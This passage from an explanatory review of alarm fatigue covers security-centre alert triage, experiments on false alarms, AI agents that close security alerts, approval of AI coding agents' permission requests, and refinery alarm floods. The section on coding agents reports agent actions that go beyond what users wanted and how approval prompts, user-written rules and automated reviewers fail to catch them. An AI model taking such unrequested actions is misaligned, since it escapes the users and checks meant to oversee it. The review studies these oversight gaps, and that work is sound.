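| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

About one alert in 13,000 came from a successful attack, which is consistent with Axelsson's base-rate argument. If failed attacks also count as events, the predictive value rises to at least 27%. Both ways of counting are valid, but an analyst can rarely do anything useful about a failed scan from a distant country. Some of the unknown alerts could have come from attacks that the centre never discovered.

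The centre dealt with 45% of alerts by automatically blocking their source. That left nearly 14,000 a day for a team of nine. If all nine had worked every day, each would have had to judge one alert every 19 seconds throughout an eight-hour shift.

One successful attack can set off many alerts, so the number of alerts from successful attacks is a poor measure of the number of attacks. In November 2021, an attacker got into a database server through an account with no password and used the server to scan other machines and guess passwords. The centre's tools produced 1,101 alerts in about three and a half hours. If the table includes all of these, this attack accounts for all but 13 of the 1,114 alerts in the top row.

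The break-in itself triggered no alert. The first came at 3:44 in the morning, two minutes after the attacker connected, and an analyst recognised the attack at 7:11. Yang and colleagues point out that an attacker who had stayed quiet after getting in would have been hard to detect. Four of the 11 attacks could not have been detected even by checking every network alert.

### An experiment with 50% and 86% false alarms

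Measurements like these can't show how false alarms affect an analyst's judgment, because nobody knows how the same analysts would have done with better alerts. Layman and Roden (2023) tested this effect in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, using volunteers at an American university, many of them from computing courses. They analysed the results of 51 people, each of whom judged 50 alarms about "impossible travel", where someone logs in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins.

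Each alarm showed the two cities, the time between logins, the numbers of successful and failed logins, the type of internet provider, and the likelihood that the person had used a virtual private network, which can make a user appear to be in another country. A guide explained how to weigh these clues. The volunteers either escalated the alarm or dismissed it, and got no feedback. Of the 50 alarms, 25 were true in one group and seven were true in the other. Layman and Roden use "false alarm rate" to mean the share of alarms that were false, which was 50% in the first group and 86% in the second.

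| | 50% false | 86% false |
|---|---|---|
| Share of true alarms escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Share of escalated alarms that were true (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Total time (median) | 13.4 min | 18.8 min |
| Share of decisions that were correct (mean) | 75% | 76% |

The groups did not differ reliably in the share of true alarms they caught (their sensitivity). The group with more false alarms took 40% longer, and the share of its escalations that were true (its precision) was 47 percentage points lower. Layman and Roden conclude that fewer false alarms would make analysts considerably more accurate.

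But precision is a predictive value, so it falls when true alarms become rarer, even if people judge every alarm equally well. On average, the 50% group escalated 78% of true alarms, and 75% of its decisions were correct, so it must have escalated about 28% of false alarms. At the same rates, someone judging the other group's alarms would escalate 5.5 of the seven true alarms and 12 of the 43 false ones, for a precision of 31%. The actual median was 33%, so the rarity of true alarms can account for the whole drop.

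The same calculation suggests that the 86% group escalated only about 23% of its false alarms. It also caught a smaller share of true alarms on average (69%, against 78%), although its median was slightly higher. Fewer escalations of both kinds would fit the stricter criterion people adopt when targets are rare. The evidence is weak, though, because each person in this group had only seven true alarms, so a single miss lowered their score by 14 points.

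The extra time may also come from the mix of true and false alarms. Dismissing a false alarm means finding an innocent explanation, which could take longer than spotting an obvious attack. If everyone needed about 7.5 seconds for a true alarm and 23.7 for a false one, the first group would average 15.6 seconds per alarm and the second 21.4, as they did in the experiment. Layman and Roden say someone still needs to compare the times for true and false alarms.

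The experiment doesn't show that false alarms made anyone worse at telling an attack from a business trip, but false alarms would still be a practical problem. Two in three of the escalations that reach the senior analyst would be false, and the junior analyst would spend more time producing escalations.

### Right answers without reasons

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested 12 professional analysts on alerts from the security operations centre where they worked, in one of the German-speaking countries. The analysts knew the network and could use their normal tools. They had 30 minutes for six past cases, two of which were real threats, and for each case they had to say whether the alarm was true and explain why.

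The 12 participants were right in 60 of 72 decisions (83%) but gave a valid explanation for only 22, or 23 if the paper's results by case are added up. All 12 recognised a scheduled scan by the centre's own security scanner, and eight explained it properly. Eleven correctly dismissed alerts caused by a developer's ordinary activity, but only one could explain why it was harmless. Participants with more experience or confidence did not reliably give better explanations.

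Moosmann and colleagues conclude that the analysts relied on intuition, which can work well for alerts like those they see every day. If most alerts are harmless, an analyst who dismisses whatever looks familiar will usually be right, sometimes without a good reason. But that analyst would also dismiss an attack that looks like routine traffic. In the study, the analysts wrongly dismissed four of the 24 alarms on the two real threats and left one unanswered.

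However, a poor written explanation doesn't prove poor reasoning. The analysts had about five minutes per case, and the researchers rejected answers that merely repeated the detector's message, even if the message was correct. Some of the right answers were also debatable. The paper classes an alert about a Windows connection check as false, but calls it true in a footnote because that machine should never have made the check. Several analysts complained that information was missing when it was in the logs or the list of machines. If they couldn't find it in five minutes, better search tools might help them more than better detectors.

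### Ranking alerts by risk

Software can take over some of this searching. Ndichu and colleagues divide the work into four stages: filtering out alerts that are probably harmless, ranking the rest, linking alerts that belong to the same attack, and using language models to help analysts interpret them. Only a few of the 87 main studies in their survey tested a system in a working centre.

Ranking does not have to involve machine learning. Risk-based alerting scores each alert with simple rules about the alerts around it. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested five such rules on eight sets of alerts. An alert scored higher if:

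- its detection rule had a high severity level
- many alerts came from the same machine within a short time
- several different kinds of alert came from the same machine
- alerts of its kind were rare
- alerts of its kind did not occur at regular intervals.

With all five combined, a randomly chosen true alert ranked above a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for severity alone. One dataset had 44 true alerts among 9,186. An analyst who reviewed only the top 10% of the combined ranking would have seen 43 of the 44, and nearly 5% of the alerts reviewed would have been true, compared with 0.5% of the whole dataset. Ranking by severity alone would have put about 29 of the 44 in the top 10%.

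The most useful rules looked for many alerts, or many kinds of alert, close together. Rules based on rarity did no better than chance on average. The server that attackers took over at the supercomputing centre would have ranked high by number of alerts, since it set off 1,100 in a period when the average machine set off 0.14.

These results depend partly on counting alerts that came after the one being scored. When the rules used only earlier alerts, the average fell from 92% to 75%, hardly better than using severity alone. Including later alerts in live use would mean waiting perhaps half an hour before ranking each one. That delay may be acceptable where analysts take more than three hours to notice an attack, but not if the attacker needs only ten minutes. Only one of the eight datasets contained the normal activity of a real company. An attacker who knew the rules could also try to evade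 them by spreading the attack over several days.

### AI agents that investigate and close alerts

When a system only ranks alerts, a person still has to investigate them. Newer systems investigate with AI agents, which are language models that can run searches and act on the results. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes one that searches the logs for evidence about an alert and then judges whether the alert is true. Such an agent might look up what else the same machine did that hour, then check whether the address it communicated with appears in other alerts. Once it has enough evidence, the agent closes the alert or escalates it to a person with its reasons.

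*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five agent designs on 1,247 alerts recorded on a test network during a four-day attack. The attack caused 225 of the alerts. Every design used GPT-4.1, an old OpenAI model from April 2025. The best design was also the simplest. It made a few searches and then decided, and it wrongly closed 40% of the attack alerts. The worst design wrongly closed 70%.

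Many of the errors followed searches that found nothing. One design closed 99% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, but only 30% when at least one did. An empty result can mean that nothing happened, or that the agent searched for the wrong machine or the wrong hour. Across the five designs, agents closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 82% of those were harmless. That is the same percentage as among all the alerts, so the empty searches had given the agents practically no evidence either way.

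Asking an agent to review its own decision introduced more errors than it fixed. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions and overturned 79 right ones, mostly without any new evidence. In another, it corrected 25 wrong decisions and overturned 132 right ones.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that divides the work. One agent investigates and commits to a proposed decision. A second agent, which can't see the first one's private reasoning, looks for contradictions and missing evidence. A third agent decides or orders another round of searches. The third agent may close an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless or the investigation was thorough enough. With the same model, this system missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people. About 95% of the alerts it sent were from the attack.

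The improvement is large, but the test was easier than it sounds. The researchers designed the system after studying failures on the same alerts. Also, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules for web-server errors, and neither rule produced any harmless alerts in the sample. A one-line filter that escalated every web-server error and closed everything else would have missed only five attack alerts and escalated no harmless ones. The agents had no way of knowing this. On an ordinary network, harmless web errors are common, and telling them from an attack is much harder.

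### What a filter hides

The effect of a filter on an analyst depends on how rare attacks are. In that test 18% of alerts came from the attack, far more than in a real centre. Suppose instead that 100 of 100,000 alerts come from attacks and the agents make errors at the same rates as in the test. Suppose also that an analyst needs 21 seconds per alert, the average for Layman and Roden's volunteers with mostly false alarms:

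| Filter | Alerts that reach the analyst | From attacks | PPV | Time needed | Attack alerts hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% | about 590 hours | 0 |
| Best simple agent | about 160 | 60 | 38% | under 1 hour | 40 |
| Redesigned system | about 1,270 | 97 | 7.6% | 7.5 hours | 3 |

The redesigned system's predictive value falls from 95% in the test to under 8% here, only because attacks are rarer. The simple agent's 38% is uncertain because it is based on a single harmless alert that the agent escalated in the test.

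An analyst with 7.5 hours to review alerts would do far better with the redesigned system. Without a filter, 1,270 alerts picked at random would include about one from an attack. The filter should also make attacks easier to recognise, because they make up a larger share of what the analyst sees. This filter mostly removes harmless alerts, whereas the email filter in the prevalence paradox removed attacks, so the paradox doesn't arise here.

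The simple agent sends fewer alerts, and a larger share of them are true, so it looks better on two measures a manager might watch. The 40 attack alerts it closed appear in neither figure, because nobody looks at closed alerts. Even with the better system, checking a sample of closed alerts would rarely reveal a missed attack, since only about one in 33,000 would come from an attack. Planting test attacks and counting how many the filter closes would work better, as long as the test attacks resemble real ones.

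The harm from hidden alerts depends on which attacks they belong to. If an attack sets off 1,100 alerts, some will almost certainly get past a filter that misses 3%, or even 40%, of attack alerts, but an attack that sets off only one alert disappears completely if the filter closes it. The attacks most likely to be missed are therefore quiet ones, which leave few traces for an agent's searches to find. Filters can also miss the same kind of alert repeatedly. All five simple designs missed the same 26 attack alerts, and 20 of those came from one type of website scan.

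### Approving an AI agent's requests

Software developers now face a similar sorting task when they use AI coding agents, which may ask for permission before running a command or changing certain files. These requests resemble alarms from a detector with a very low threshold, because whole categories of action trigger them and nearly all of the actions are harmless.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent accepted 93% of permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. By comparison, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure for an automated reviewer instead of people. Of an illustrative 10,000 actions by OpenAI's agent, 720 needed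 review, and the reviewer approved 713 of those, or 99%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users may also reject more plans because they disagree with them, rather than because they read them more carefully. Finding out whether people notice danger requires showing them a dangerous request.

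Anthropic ran a study with 1,053 paid testers, who worked in a test environment without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of testers refused it. The share who refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

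The decline looks like a cry-wolf effect, since every earlier request had been harmless. But about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in the session, so long exposure during the session can't explain most of the failure. They may have brought the habit from their own work, failed to understand the command, or cared little about a computer that wasn't theirs. Anthropic ran the study to support making the automated check its default, and didn't report what share of harmless requests the check blocked in the same test.

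*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, 64% of whom said they often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was 61%, not reliably different from the 67% among the rest. Knowing that something can go wrong evidently doesn't make developers read requests more closely. Those who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%, against 43%), even after the researchers allowed for how much they used agents.

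The laboratory findings on checking explain part of this. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and reading each request properly takes ten seconds. A developer then spends 2.8 hours reading for every dangerous request, so reading is worthwhile only if approving that request would do more harm than losing 2.8 hours of work. If the developer recognises only half of the dangerous requests, the figure doubles. Losing a company's database is clearly worse than that, but losing an afternoon's work may not be.

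Users who read an agent's request may still be unable to tell whether to approve it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and in 31 of them the request hadn't shown what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. In 80 of the reports, including a few of those 31, users had let the agent act without asking. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), practitioners judged requests by their risk, scope and fit with the task, which is hard to do if the request shows only a command.

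Operators can ignore most alarms and keep working, as a pilot can keep flying, but a developer who ignores an AI agent's request for approval leaves the agent waiting. The quickest way back to work is to approve the request. Doubt about the warnings therefore leads developers to approve requests rather than ignore them, and approving every request is equivalent to ignoring every alarm.

Letting people decide in advance doesn't necessarily help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared approval of each action, automated review, and rules that users wrote themselves. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, and the users' own rules blocked the fewest actions that went too far. People had explicitly approved most of those actions when the agent asked.

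Automated review reduces the number of requests, but it has the same trade-off between false alarms and misses as any detector. The first stage of Anthropic's filter wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. A second stage, which reconsiders only what the first has blocked, cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, about 1% of the first stage's blocks would be correct, compared with 17% after the second.

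In OpenAI's example, the developer would have received three requests instead of 720. Those three are much more likely to need a real decision, so the alarm research suggests that people would take them more seriously. Testing this would require planting dangerous requests among the remaining ones, as Anthropic did with a much larger set of requests.

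## Alarm floods and nuisance alarms in process plants

In oil refineries, chemical plants and power stations, most alarms correctly report a condition, such as a tank that is too full or a pipe that is too hot, but few require the operator to act. When something has gone wrong, hundreds can arrive within minutes. An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. The alarms go to the board operator, who sits in a control room and sends outside operators to look at the equipment.

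### How one fault sets off many alarms

A plant alarm usually consists of a sensor, such as one that measures the level of liquid in a drum, and a limit that engineers set. When the reading crosses that limit, the control system sounds an alarm and adds it to a list on the operator's screen. Many measurements have two limits. One drum at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, had a "high" alarm at 68% full and a "high-high" alarm at 70%. In September 2022 its level jumped from 47% to 89% within five minutes, so both alarms went off almost together for a single event.

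Disturbances also spread through the pipes that connect equipment. If a pump stops, the flow downstream falls, the vessel it was emptying fills up, and the vessel it was filling runs low. Each change can set off a correct alarm, though the operator needs to know only that the pump has stopped. When operators shut a unit down on purpose, its low-flow and low-pressure alarms go off for conditions they intended.

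*Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* (Herdt, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2025) lists these connections as a common cause of nuisance alarms, along with small fluctuations and messages unrelated to safety. Small fluctuations cause chattering, in which a reading hovers around its limit and repeatedly sets off the same alarm.

A hundred alarms in a flood may come from one fault, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. During a flood, the operator has little doubt that the plant is in trouble, but it is hard to work out where the trouble started and what to do about it.

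### Disbelief, lack of time and failure to find the alarm

An operator may fail to respond to a true alarm because they do not believe it (the cry-wolf effect), have not reached it yet, or have not picked it out from the other alarms.

In a flood, alarms can arrive faster than an operator can handle them. If each alarm takes a minute to read, understand and act on, ten alarms in ten minutes fill the operator's time. If 20 arrive in ten minutes, ten are still waiting at the end, and an operator who takes them in order won't reach the next new alarm until ten minutes after it arrives. This backlog builds up even if the operator believes every alarm, and dismissing most alarms at a glance clears it much faster, so some disbelief is useful in a flood.

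The length of the alarm list would matter less if operators could spot the important alarm at once instead of working through the list in order. Spotting it depends on how the screen displays priorities and on whether the operator recognises what the alarm means. A plant that wants to help its operators therefore has to know whether they lack time, have trouble finding the important alarm, or have trouble finding the fault. Removing useless alarms helps with all three problems, but a second operator mainly adds time, and a better overview of the plant mainly helps with finding the fault.

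### Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of 24 July 1994, a severe electrical storm disturbed Texaco's refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Lightning started a fire at the unit that distils crude oil, and staff shut that unit down. During the morning they also shut down the units it supplied, except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products.

*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes what happened next. A valve at the outlet of one vessel was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept filling the vessel with flammable liquid, which could escape only through the pressure-relief system into the pipes leading to the flare, where a refinery burns off waste gas. Those pipes could not handle so much liquid, and one failed. About 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour escaped, reached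 a source of ignition about 110 metres away and exploded.

By then, the operators had faced what HSE calls a barrage of alarms for five hours. In the last 11 minutes, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. If each alarm had taken one operator a minute to handle, both would have been busy for more than two hours. Their screens also gave no proper overview of the process.

No alarm could directly indicate to the operators that the valve was shut, because the control system recorded it as open. They could have worked it out by comparing how much liquid was entering the vessel with how much was leaving. That required an overview as well as some time to think, and fewer alarms would have given them only the time.

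HSE attributes the explosion to a combination of failures in management, equipment and control systems. It lists poor maintenance, a plant change that nobody had properly assessed, attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down, and too many alarms, which made the operators' response less effective.

### Toledo, 2022

The refinery BP operated near Toledo had a similar accident 28 years later. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but doesn't regulate companies, reported on it in *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024).

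On the morning of 20 September 2022, a pipe fitting broke and leaked naphtha, a flammable liquid made from crude oil. Staff shut down the unit that treats naphtha but kept the tower that distils crude oil running. The naphtha from that tower could then go only to a storage area, and the tower was unstable all day. From about 7 am, the operators' console, which one person normally ran, received at least ten alarms in every ten-minute period except two. It received 3,712 alarms in nearly 12 hours, or one every 12 seconds on average.

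The night shift took over shortly before 5 pm:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:56 | An operator starts to cut off the light crude oil, to reduce the amount of naphtha |
| 5:40 | The change upsets the tower, and a naphtha drum quickly fills to 89% |
| 5:41 | Operators open a valve to send the excess naphtha to a gas plant that is out of service |
| 5:53 | Two high-level alarms sound for a tower in the gas plant |
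| 6:06 | An operator shelves both alarms, which removes them from the active list for a time |
| 6:09 | The gas plant's tower overflows into the fuel gas drum, which normally holds gas |
| 6:10 | The fuel gas drum's high-level alarm sounds |
| 6:15 | Its high-high alarm sounds |
| 6:16 | An operator radios outside staff to check the drum |
| 6:20 | Naphtha reaches a furnace, which gives off black smoke |
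| 6:39 | Two workers draining the drum have begun to release naphtha onto the ground |
| 6:46 | The vapour ignites |
| 7:04 | An operator realises where the naphtha is coming from and closes the valve |

The fire killed the two workers, brothers Ben and Max Morrissey. They may have thought the liquid was a water-based solution, as other staff did.

The six-minute delay in responding to the fuel gas drum's first alarm seems to have come from overload rather than disbelief. The operator who called the outside staff told them to check the drum as soon as possible. The console had received 55 alarms between 6:10 and 6:17, and one operator remembered feeling "very overwhelmed". The delay occurred even though the drum's alarm was colour-coded as high priority.

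The operators' failure to pick out the important alarm may have mattered even more. Between 5:30 and 6:45, the most frequent alarm was for high flow from the gas plant to the fuel gas drum, the route the naphtha was taking. At 6:30 it sounded 22 times in one minute. CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. The operators almost certainly saw it, but they may not have realised that the meter, which normally measured gas, was now detecting liquid. Or they may have taken it for another chattering alarm because it sounded so often.

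The two alarms that the operator shelved don't fit any of the three explanations well. The operators had planned for the naphtha to flow through the gas plant's tower into a drum that was only about a third full. They didn't know that the day shift had closed a valve at the bottom of the tower. The tower filling up was a sign that the plan wasn't working. But someone who had just sent a large amount of liquid there might have expected a high level and thought the alarms added no new information. If so, the operator noticed and believed the alarms but misjudged what they meant.

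A configuration error had disabled another alarm on the operators' console, the one for a gas detector near the drum. The detector picked up the escaping vapour and sounded a horn outdoors. Operators could still have found its reading on the console, but they would have had to look for it. One of the drum's level gauges also fell to zero when the workers opened a small valve beside it, making the full drum appear to be emptying.

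### How much the alarms contributed

CSB's chairperson, Steve Owens, said in *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire* (2024) that "nearly everything that could go wrong did go wrong". CSB identified the immediate cause as the release of naphtha onto the ground, and the alarm flood as one of five contributing factors. The other four were a lack of automatic safeguards, failure to shut the process down, poor policies for abnormal situations, and failure to learn from earlier incidents.

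The CSB concludes that with fewer alarms, the operators might have found the source of the naphtha and closed the valve. This is plausible, because the tower's alarms sounded 16 minutes before it overflowed and closing one valve would have stopped the flow. But the operators had opened that valve themselves and still didn't make the connection until 18 minutes after the fire started. They also lacked information that no alarm provided, such as what the day shift had closed.

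The plant's history suggests that protection against overflow should not have depended on operators responding to alarms. In 2016, engineers planning the gas plant dropped a safeguard that would have closed a valve automatically when the tower's level became too high. In 2019, naphtha overflowed along the same route into the fuel gas drum. Staff drained it safely that time, but the investigation led to no long-term action on the overflow. The refinery kept relying on operators to respond to the drum's high-level alarms but had no written instructions for doing so.

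### What the standards require

After Milford Haven, HSE commissioned a survey of alarm systems in British industry. Bransby and Jenkinson (1997), in *Alarm management in the chemical and power industries*, wrote that the survey's aim was to find the best ways to design and manage alarms, and concluded that alarm systems are very important to plant safety. In *Alarming performance*, Bransby and Jenkinson (1998) reported results from chemical and power plants and warned that a poor alarm system can lead operators to miss critical events, and that this had already contributed to several major accidents. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, their full report for HSE found that the problems at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery were widespread in industry and that companies could prevent them.

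Plants now have three main documents to follow. EEMUA 191 is a guide from an association of companies that own industrial plants. ISA-18.2 is an American standard from the International Society of Automation. IEC 62682, an international standard that builds on ISA-18.2, covers the whole life of an alarm system, from design and installation to daily operation.

Under these standards, an alarm must signal a condition that needs a response from the operator. News that a pump has started may be useful, but it isn't an alarm. Under ISA-18.2, if the operator would only pass the information on to someone else, the plant can send it through another system. HSE adds that every alarm should have a defined response, and that the operator should have enough time to carry it out before the situation gets worse. The fuel gas drum's alarm at Toledo had no defined response and left the operator too little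 time, since naphtha reached the first furnace ten minutes after the alarm sounded.

Priorities are meant to help the operator choose which alarms to deal with first. ISA-18.2 suggests making about 80% of alarms low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. The console at Toledo received 765 alarms in the 75 minutes before the fire, an average of 102 every ten minutes. If 5% of those had been high priority, an operator who looked only at them would have had about five every ten minutes. If 30% had been, there would have been about 31, too many for the priorities to be much help.

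ISA-18.2 treats an average of about six alarms an hour per operator as acceptable in normal operation, and about 12 as the most an operator can manage. More than ten alarms in ten minutes counts as a flood, and a system should be in flood less than about 1% of the time. The limit of ten is a convention, and the CSB notes that the real limit varies with the plant and the person. After a major upset, according to EEMUA 191, 20 to 100 alarms in ten minutes are hard to cope with, and with more than 100 the operator will very likely abandon the alarm system. The night shift at Toledo received between 24 and 281.

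### Removing repeated alarms

Engineers have two simple ways to stop an alarm from chattering. With a deadband, an alarm that sounds at 70% might not reset until the level falls below 67%, so a level that wobbles between 69% and 71% sets it off only once. With a delay, the alarm sounds only if the reading stays above the limit for a set time, perhaps ten seconds, but this uses up time that the operator may need. The naphtha drum at Toledo went from 65% to 89% in less than two minutes, so a one-minute delay would have let its level rise by about 12 percentage points before anyone heard the alarm.

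CSB thinks that these methods would have made the flood more manageable, and that the operators could then have stopped the naphtha. But repetition was only part of the problem. In CSB's figures, the six most frequent kinds of alarm accounted for 47% of the 765 alarms in the last 75 minutes. Without those six, the operators would still have received about 54 alarms every ten minutes. If each of the 203 kinds had sounded only once, they would have received 27 every ten minutes, which is still a flood and in the range that EEMUA 191 calls hard to cope with.

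Reducing the number further means suppressing alarms that are not useful in the plant's current state, such as low-flow alarms in a unit that staff have shut down. The refinery already did some of this. However, someone has to decide in advance which alarms will be useless, and may be wrong. The gas plant at Toledo was officially out of service, so a simple rule based on that status could have silenced its alarms while operators were filling it with naphtha.

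### How a monthly average hides a flood

ISA-18.2 applies its targets to at least 30 days of data. By that measure, the console at Toledo often looked good:

| Period in 2022 | Alarms per hour | Share of ten-minute periods in flood |
|---|---|---|
| February | 5.7 | 0.3% |
| March | 8.1 | 1.3% |
| July (restart after maintenance) | 31.2 | 13.1% |
| 19 September | 9.5 | 0.7% |
| 20 September | 254.5 | 68.8% |

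If the flood before the fire had occurred in a 30-day month otherwise like February, its 3,712 alarms would have raised the month's average from 5.7 alarms an hour to about 10.7, still below the 12 that an operator can supposedly manage. The share of time in flood would have risen to about 1.9%, missing the 1% target, which March also missed. By these two measures, a month that included one of the worst days in the refinery's history would have looked only somewhat worse than March.

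The CSB points out that a 1% target for time in flood allows about 7.2 hours a month, so a plant could have a seven-hour flood in a single shift every month and still meet it. ISA-18.2 recommends recording each flood's duration, number of alarms and peak alarm rate, but sets no targets for them.

CSB made seven recommendations. It asked the refinery's new owner, Ohio Refining Company, to install automatic protection against overflows, improve its policy for abnormal situations, make clear that employees may stop unsafe work, especially during alarm floods, and use EEMUA's limits for the period after an upset. It asked the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association, for two publications on preventing overflows, and asked ISA to add targets for single floods to its standard.

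CSB closed its recommendation on the refinery's alarms on 19 December 2024, satisfied with what the company had done (*Recommendation Status Change Summary*). The company now measures floods daily as well as monthly, and its engineers review each case in which a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes. A review of which alarms the company needs has also significantly reduced the load on the console involved in the accident. The recommendation to ISA was still open on 13 May 2025, but ISA had agreed to carry it out and had given a timetable (CSB, *Recommendation Status Change Summary*, 2025).

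Targets for single floods would reveal days like 20 September, but they count alarms regardless of how useful they are. The operator at Toledo shelved the two alarms for the gas plant's tower, which could only lower the count but removed the operators' best early warning of the overflow.

### Predicting who will cope

A plant might also monitor the operator for signs of trouble. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with 92 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students, who ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had ordinary alarms and printed procedures. A second group also had a system that prioritized critical alarms, a third had the procedures on screen as well, and a fourth had all of this plus advice from an AI system.

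Each volunteer dealt with three faults, and only the last, a cooling failure, caused an alarm flood. They had to keep the reactor from overheating for the 18 minutes a colleague outside would have needed to fix the fault. The group with prioritised alarms let the reactor overheat less often than the group with ordinary alarms, and kept it under control for longer. The groups hardly differed on the other two faults, which caused few alarms. Moving the procedures from paper to the screen made little further difference during the flood.

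Prioritising seems to have helped without reducing the number of alarms, which did not differ reliably between the first two groups. This suggests that the volunteers' main problem was finding the important alarms. But the researchers counted alarms in the simulator's records, which may include some that the system did not display.

Amazu and colleagues then used records of the volunteers' behaviour to predict whether they would respond correctly. The records showed, for example, how many alarms a person acknowledged or silenced, how many displays they opened, and how soon they switched a control to manual. The researchers used two statistical models and report that some of these measures were useful predictors. Control systems can already record such actions, so operators would not have to wear sensors. A supervisor could use the predictions to send help before an operator fell too far behind.

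The same action can mean different things, though. Amazu and colleagues suggest that acknowledging many alarms can be a sign that a person has missed the critical one. Yet in their alarm flood, the group with prioritised alarms acknowledged more alarms than the group with ordinary ones and did better. Their response time for the flood is also close to being a measure of the result itself. They defined it by the person's last action before the temperature shot up, so nobody could calculate it in time to prevent the overheating. A model for a real control room would need measures that are available before the outcome, and it would need to be tested on experienced operators.

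### Muting alarms that the operator expects

Herdt and colleagues used eye tracking to identify alarms an operator doesn't need. They count an alarm as a nuisance if the operator has already anticipated it, because it then interrupts but adds no information. In their study, 24 engineering students watched changing readings and clicked on any they thought would set off an alarm within four seconds. At the same time, they had to keep the water in a tank between 20% and 60%.

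A camera below the screen tracked the students' eyes. If a student looked at a reading at least twice between one and four seconds before its alarm, the software could mute that alarm. A muted alarm showed a silent yellow outline instead of a chime and yellow highlight. The software also required a reason to expect an alarm, so the reading had to be close to its limit, fluctuating strongly, or on course to cross the limit, depending on the version.

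Students preferred all three versions to ordinary alarms, but muting did not reliably improve their control of the tank. Their eye movements did give some indication of whether they expected an alarm. The odds that a student had correctly predicted an alarm were about 3.9 times as high when the software muted it as when it didn't. Even so, the link is too weak to be a safe basis for silencing alarms. If students had predicted 40% of the unmuted alarms, for example, they would have predicted about 72% of the muted ones and been surprised by the rest.

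The students were also looking at the readings to predict alarms. In a real control room, an operator may look at a reading for other reasons, or look at it without understanding it, as people in search experiments sometimes look straight at a rare target without recognising it. An operator who has just sent naphtha to a tower, as at Toledo, might well watch the tower's level rise towards the limit. The software would then mute the alarm, even if the operator hadn't realised that the tower was about to overflow.

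## Alarms that show how likely they are to be true

The priority of a plant alarm depends on how serious the condition is and how soon someone must act. A graded alarm, which researchers call a likelihood alarm, shows how likely it is that the condition exists. For example, a yellow light might mean a possible fault and a red light an almost certain one.

A graded alarm uses evidence that a two-state alarm discards. A detector that sounds whenever its reading passes 60 treats 61 and 95 alike, although a reading of 95 is much more likely to come from a real event. Engineers can keep the threshold at 60 and add a second one at 85, so that readings between the two give a warning and higher ones give an alarm. This changes neither the detector's sensitivity nor which readings set it off.

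### Splitting 100 alarms

Suppose that a two-state alarm sounds 100 times and is right 20% of the time. A second threshold might split those alarms like this:

| | Alarms | True | False | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state alarm | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Graded alarm, top level | 20 | 14 | 6 | 70% |
| Graded alarm, lower level | 80 | 6 | 74 | 7.5% |

There are still 20 true alarms, so the lower level has to be worse than the original pool if the top level is better.

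If misses and needless responses are equally bad and nobody can check whether an alarm is true, an operator with the two-state alarm makes the fewest wrong decisions, 20, by ignoring it. With the graded alarm, responding only to the top level leads to six needless responses and six misses, or 12 wrong decisions. An operator who has time for only 20 responses would catch four real events on average with the two-state alarm and 14 with the graded one.

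The gain depends on the response threshold, the lowest predictive value at which a response is worthwhile. Grading changes the best decision only if that threshold lies between 7.5% and 70%. If a miss is more than about 12 times as bad as a needless response, the operator should respond to both levels, and the grades only help the operator decide which alarms to deal with first. If a quick check is possible, the operator could also respond to top-level alarms at once and check the others before responding.

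### Tests alongside a tracking task

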